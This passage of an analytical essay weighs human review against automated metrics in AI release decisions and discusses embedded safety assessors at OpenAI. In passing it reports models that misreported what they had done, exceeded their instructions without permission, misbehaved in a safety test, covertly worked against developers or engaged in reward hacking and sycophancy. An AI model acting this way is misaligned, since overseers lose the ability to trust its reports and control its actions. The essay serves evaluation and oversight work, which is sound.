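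Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions. An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had no redactions, although its formal terms were worse because Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. The reviewers had worked only from a report that Anthropic gave them, so they probably had fewer secrets to reveal. Greater access can therefore improve evaluators' conclusions while leaving readers less able to check them.

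OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans in detail. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed, and will be able to sample checkpoints from it. Apollo will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will examine how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

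Critics say this is much less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The Slack restriction would matter a good deal in a case like HH, because the employees' clearest warning was reportedly posted there.

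The published terms give these assessors access and a right to report, but no vote on whether a model is released. Transluce comes closest to having a say. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its full findings will go to the board committee that can delay a launch, though the public version cannot include results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's risk assessments as periodic reviews of a whole company, and they are not tied to releases. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo warned that the new programmes "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

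These four assessors also have a different job from the Model Behavior team. None of them is responsible for comparing the finalists for a ChatGPT update and saying which one users should get. Transluce's review of tests for manipulation comes closest to the GPT-4o problem, and it might have revealed in advance that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. If another version passes its tests and users prefer it, but it feels slightly off, OpenAI's own testers will probably be the ones to notice.

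## Which evaluation should decide a release

After it withdrew the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let testers' objections block a launch even when the measured results look good. The organisers of the WMT translation contest let human rankings override automatic ones. Both policies rest on much the same argument:

1. A developer should release the candidate that will work best for the people who use it.
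2. Careful review measures how well a candidate works more directly than automated evaluation does.
3. An automated score becomes a worse guide once developers train models to raise it.
4. So when the two conflict, the developer should follow the careful review.

### The case for careful review

A release should depend on quality in use, but users also care about speed. In March 2026 Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had shown that the change slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. Users preferred higher intelligence to shorter waits, and the company reversed the change 34 days later. Anthropic had measured both effects but misjudged which one mattered more to users. Even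 complete agreement between a benchmark and an expert panel about quality would not show whether users care more about quality or speed.

Careful review is more direct because the reviewer looks at the work itself. An expert can recognise good business advice in unfamiliar words, which a word-matching metric such as BLEU cannot do. But a reviewer who only reads a model's answers doesn't see how people use them. In the British study of medical advice, doctors who read only the models' replies to full descriptions would have missed how badly the models served ordinary users.

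There is good evidence from translation that optimising for a score makes it a weaker measure, and the same may be true of safety tests. In the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, several kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from high rates in the previous model to almost zero. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had investigated an earlier incident involving AI agents, is quoted by the news site Transformer as suspecting "whack-a-mole", meaning that OpenAI had suppressed particular problems without fixing their cause. The UK's AI Security Institute then built a test around that summer's incidents, and GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in it. Developers can also over-optimise for human reviewers, but an expert panel supplies far fewer ratings to train on than a scoring program does.

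OpenAI and Lambert both defend giving people's impressions more weight. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded that it must "be critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing". Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as saying, "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." Bezos says this happens because companies usually collect the data properly but measure the wrong thing. His explanation fits the GPT-4o case well, but the claim is less convincing as a general rule, because people remember the anecdotes that proved right and forget the ones that didn't.

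These arguments justify giving careful review more weight than an automated score of the same precision, but not following the review in every conflict, because a small review can be wrong by chance.

### The case for automated evaluation

Wei and Jia (2021) argue in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* that an automatic metric can be better than human ratings at identifying the best system. In their analysis, human ratings are right on average but noisy, while metrics have a consistent bias but very little noise, because a developer can run them on as many outputs as it likes. If the bias is small, the metric will identify the better system more often than a small human review will.

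Suppose model Q is truly 2 points better than model P, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 20 points. If experts rate 100 questions, their average difference has a standard error of 2 points, so they will prefer the wrong model about 16% of the time. A metric that scores 10,000 questions has a standard error of 0.2 points. If it is biased towards P by 1 point, it will still show Q ahead by about 1 point and almost always pick the right model. A bias of 3 points would make it almost always pick P.

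Wei and Jia compared human evaluation with automated metrics on 1,324 pairs of translation systems from the WMT contests of 2016 to 2019. BERTScore, a metric that compares the meaning of a translation with that of a reference, was as accurate at picking the better system as 600 human judgments per system. They also found that even an annotator who always gave each translation its true score would need at least 10,000 judgments to reliably detect a difference of 1 point out of 100, because some sentences happen to suit one system. The top five Chinese-to-English systems in 2019 were within 3 points of one another. In the 2020 contest, people and most metrics disagreed about one pair of systems, and a second human evaluation agreed with the metrics.

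The argument depends on the metric having little bias, and the amount of bias varies by task. Wei and Jia estimated that BERTScore put about 9% of the translation pairs in the wrong order, while the best metric they tried for summaries got 29% wrong. They also assumed that the human raters, a mix of crowd workers and researchers, had no bias. Professional translators have since disagreed with such raters about which systems are best, so 600 judgments may not be the right figure for expert review.

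Careful review has other weaknesses that more ratings would not fix. Reviewers' standards can drift as they get used to better models, so a score of 70 this year may not reflect the same quality as a 70 last year. OpenAI says its testers rely partly on "judgment and taste", which are hard to hold constant. A developer can check for drift by mixing some old outputs into each new batch. Lambert also says that it can be hard to tell whether a model is really odd or the tester is imagining it, and that relying on such impressions "feels risky".

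An informal review, such as a conversation in which three colleagues say a model feels wrong, also can't be rerun and leaves little that anyone can inspect later. By contrast, a developer that keeps the test questions and the weights can rerun a benchmark a year after the release and find out why a candidate passed. A written protocol for the review solves much of this problem, provided the developer keeps the individual verdicts as well as the average.

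Reviewers may also feel pressure to approve a release. Most of them work for the developer, and an objection may delay a launch that their colleagues have spent months preparing. Managers can also influence automated evaluation by choosing which tests count, but if they fix the tests in advance, the scores are harder to influence than an employee's verdict. Pressure would have less effect if reviewers recorded their verdicts separately, before seeing one another's opinions or the benchmark scores.

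Automated tests have an advantage in finding rare failures. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 such tasks would almost certainly appear. People would need about 4,500 hours to review that many tasks at five minutes each. But the tasks have to provoke the failure, and the UK institute's scenario may have revealed more about one kind of misbehaviour than a larger number of ordinary tasks would have.

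Finally, developers can run automated tests on every candidate, which keeps good ones from being overlooked but can also eliminate them before people evaluate them. At Microsoft, according to the 2021 study by Kocmi and colleagues, developers used BLEU to choose which new translation models would get human evaluation, and people then made the final decision. In 203 pairs of systems where human evaluators had found a clear difference, BLEU ranked the two systems in the opposite order. The median BLEU gap in those pairs was 1.3 points, which many researchers would have treated as reliable.

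Kocmi and colleagues found what they call indirect evidence that BLEU affected which models Microsoft released. When the company's new models were compared with other companies' systems, BLEU agreed with human raters on 90.7% of the clear differences and the learned metric COMET on 98.4%. When they were compared with Microsoft's earlier models, BLEU's agreement rose to 99.4%, slightly above COMET's. The likely reason is that developers had already discarded models that people would have liked but that had low BLEU scores. The evidence is indirect because nobody had rated the discarded models, and the remaining pairs may simply have been easy to rank. If this explanation is right, Microsoft released worse models than it could have, even though people always made the final decision.

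### Ranking, vetoing and postponing

People disagree about who should decide partly because they treat three of a developer's decisions as one: choosing the best of several acceptable candidates, rejecting a candidate as unacceptable, and putting off a decision until there is more evidence.

When all the candidates are acceptable, the developer should choose the one with the highest estimated quality, even if its lead could be due to chance. The developer has to release something, and choosing the wrong candidate does little harm if they are close in quality. Vetoing a candidate requires a different standard, because a model may be the best on average and still do something unacceptable. Postponing the release to gather more evidence makes sense only if that evidence could change the decision and is worth the delay.

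OpenAI faced such a decision in September 2026, shortly before the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had done, and it went beyond its instructions without asking permission. A ranking by ability would have put it first, and a weighted score might have too. OpenAI held it back because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems.

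News reports differed on whether OpenAI had cancelled the release or postponed it. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models instead, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay. New results could change the decision only if OpenAI meant to repair and retest this version, which would then need better results on honesty and permission before release.

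The case shows that OpenAI will give up a more capable model because of its behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people and tests disagree, because the researchers' concerns matched the alignment test results.

### What a reviewer's warning is worth

How seriously a developer should take a warning depends on how often reviewers flag sound candidates as well as flawed ones. Suppose 5% of candidates have a serious flaw, and reviewers flag 60% of the flawed candidates and 15% of the sound ones. The results for 2,000 candidates would be as follows.

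| | Flawed | Sound | Risk of a flaw | Hold back if a bad release costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 1,900 | 5% | 19 needless delays |
| Flagged | 60 | 285 | 17% | 4.75 needless delays |
| Not flagged | 40 | 1,615 | 2.4% | 40 needless delays |

The last column comes from comparing two expected costs. Let p be the risk of a flaw, B the cost of releasing a flawed candidate, and D the cost of holding back a sound one. Releasing costs pB on average and holding back costs (1 − p)D, so holding back is cheaper when

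B / D > (1 − p) / p.

This assumes that the developer would find and fix the flaw during the delay. If it might not, delay is worth less.

A flagged candidate is still probably sound, since 285 of the 345 flags are false alarms. But if a bad release does ten times as much harm as a needless delay, the developer should hold back a flagged candidate, even though it should release one it knows nothing about. Managers may therefore be making a mistake when they dismiss a warning because the reviewers' warnings are usually wrong.

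A single correct warning, such as the one about GPT-4o, is weak evidence that reviewers should have a veto. It shows that they can detect at least one kind of flaw, but not how often they flag sound candidates, and the risk implied by a flag depends on that rate. If the same reviewers flagged only 2% of sound candidates, a flag would mean a 61% risk. If they flagged 60%, it would mean a 5% risk, which is no higher than before the flag.

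Learning the false-alarm rate takes a long time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its account of the April failure. Even if four were sound and testers flagged none of them, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly have been as high as 50%. A strict veto makes the rate even harder to learn, because a developer that never releases flagged candidates doesn't find out which were sound.

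A developer can test its reviewers more quickly by asking them to judge older versions whose behaviour in use it already knows, without identifying them. It can add versions with a deliberate fault to estimate how many flawed candidates reviewers catch. The developer should log every warning before the release decision and later record what happened. It should also log automated alarms, which are easier to study because a program can rerun the tests on all the old versions in a day.

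### Four rules for settling a conflict

**Careful review always prevails.** This simple rule protects a developer from a metric that training has distorted. It works well when the review is large, but with a small one the developer may be following noise. Requiring the review's result to be statistically significant creates another problem, because a small review would almost never meet that standard and the developer would default to the benchmark. The rule also comes too late for candidates that automated tests have already removed, as Microsoft's experience with BLEU suggests.

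**A weighted score.** Here the developer combines the two results, giving more weight to the more reliable one. If the metric's bias is typically about b points and the review has a standard error of s points, the most accurate average gives the review a weight of

b² / (b² + s²),

assuming that both use the same scale, that the metric has almost no noise, and that its bias is as likely to favour one candidate as the other.

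Suppose P leads by 4 points on the metric, Q leads by 3 in the review, and b is 3. If the review's standard error is 2 points, its weight is 0.69 and Q leads the combined score by 0.8 points. With a quarter as many ratings, the standard error would be 4 points, the review's weight would drop to 0.36, and P would lead by 1.5. The same disagreement can therefore reasonably lead to opposite choices, depending on the number of ratings. If the developer has trained one of the models on the metric, b is larger and the review should get more weight.

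Weighted scores suit a choice between acceptable candidates, but they are dangerous for deciding whether a candidate is acceptable at all, because a large gain in coding could offset a small rise in dishonesty. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), drawing on their work at the music service Spotify, report in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that a company needs long research and broad internal agreement to settle on one score, and that staff may find the result hard to interpret.

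Spotify decides in advance which measures a change should improve, called success measures, and which it must not make worse, called guardrails. A change goes ahead if at least one success measure improves significantly and every guardrail passes. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that without an explicit rule, different teams may apply different standards. An AI developer could include both automated safety tests and expert verdicts among its guardrails, so that either could block a release.

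When many guardrails can each veto a release, they will block many good candidates. If each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, all ten will pass it only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). To raise that to about 80%, every guardrail, as well as the test for improvement, needs a 98% chance of giving the right answer, which takes a little over twice as much data per test.

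The developer must also decide who has the burden of proof. A non-inferiority test blocks a candidate unless the evidence shows that any harm is below a set limit, while a deterioration test blocks it only if the evidence shows harm. The difference is large when the review is small. Suppose experts make 200 comparisons between a new version and the current one, and the developer will tolerate a win rate as low as 45%. At the usual 5% level, a non-inferiority test would block an equally good version 59% of the time. A deterioration test would let through a version with a true win rate of 45%, also 59% of the time. Spotify uses both kinds of test, but neither can make up for too few ratings.

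**A conflict triggers a targeted test.** Under this rule, the developer turns the objection into a specific question and designs a test to answer it. If testers say a model is too flattering, for example, reviewers could compare its feedback on good business plans with its feedback on bad ones.

Suppose the test fails 80% of flawed candidates and 5% of sound ones, and its mistakes are independent of the reviewers'. Among the 345 flagged candidates in the table, those that fail the test then have a 77% chance of being flawed, and those that pass have a 4% chance. If a bad release does as much harm as ten needless delays, the developer should hold back the candidates that fail and release those that pass. Compared with holding back every flagged candidate, this avoids harm equal to 0.44 needless delays per candidate, so the test is worth running if its burden per candidate is smaller than that.

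A developer can abuse this rule by testing until it gets the answer it wants. The test above passes a flawed candidate 20% of the time, but if the developer runs three independent versions of the test and accepts any pass, that rises to 49%. The developer should choose the test and the pass mark before seeing results. When an objection is too vague to test, more reviewers can try to reproduce the impression without knowing which version of the model they are using.

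A rule for resolving conflicts between evaluations can't help when they all miss the same fault. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made two other changes to Claude Code that passed all the company's checks. One contained a bug that repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning, and human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by staff all failed to catch it. The other was an instruction to write shorter messages. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Agreement between evaluations is therefore more reassuring when they cover a wider range of things.

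On balance, a developer should use the weighted score to choose between acceptable candidates, the targeted test to resolve a specific warning, and vetoes only for a short list of serious faults. Always following the review is a reasonable alternative when the review is large or the developer has trained heavily on the metric.

### How the rules apply to three kinds of release

After **a routine update to a hosted product**, the developer can usually restore the old version quickly because it runs the model on its own servers. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o. But the developer first has to notice the fault, which can take much longer. Anthropic reversed its three changes to Claude Code after 34, 15 and 4 days.

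If a bad update does only three times as much harm as a needless delay, the calculation favours releasing even a flagged candidate. A gradual rollout reduces the harm further. Giving an update to 1% of users for a week creates as much total exposure to a fault as giving it to everyone for 1.7 hours. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release, for changes that might make the model less intelligent. The developer still has to look for the right fault during the rollout, as the GPT-4o trial showed. A cheap targeted test is worthwhile in this case, but giving every tester a strict veto probably isn't.

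Suppose a hospital wants a model to help decide which patients need urgent care, and releasing a flawed version would do 50 times as much harm as a needless delay. In the table, a candidate that the review doesn't flag still has a 2.4% risk of being flawed, and at that risk, holding it back is better if a flawed release would do more than 40 times as much harm as a needless delay. The hospital therefore shouldn't release a model on a clean review alone. If it also runs the targeted test on unflagged candidates, those that pass have a risk of about 0.5%, and release becomes the better choice.

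In such a case, failing either kind of evaluation should be enough to block the release. Automated tests can cover thousands of unusual combinations of symptoms, while doctors can notice advice that is technically correct but dangerous in practice. The hospital also needs a trial with real staff and patients.

After an open-weight release, anyone can download the model and keep a copy. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch to it. If a fault does harm for five days in a hosted model before a rollback, but for 300 days in downloaded copies, the open release does 60 times as much harm. Under the assumptions in the table, that difference justifies more testing even when reviewers have raised no objection.

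Postponing is especially valuable when releasing a model's weights, because the developer cannot take them back once they are published. The developer can first offer the model as a hosted service and watch for problems. People who have the weights can also retrain the model or remove its safeguards, which a hosted trial doesn't test, so the developer should test modified copies as well.

For ordinary faults, however, an open release can cause users less trouble than a hosted update. If the new version writes dull prose, people can keep using the old one or adjust the new one themselves, whereas an update to a hosted product may replace the old version for everyone. Faults that could hurt people who never chose the model, such as helping with cyberattacks, require the stricter standard. The weighted score is still good enough for choosing between two harmless versions.
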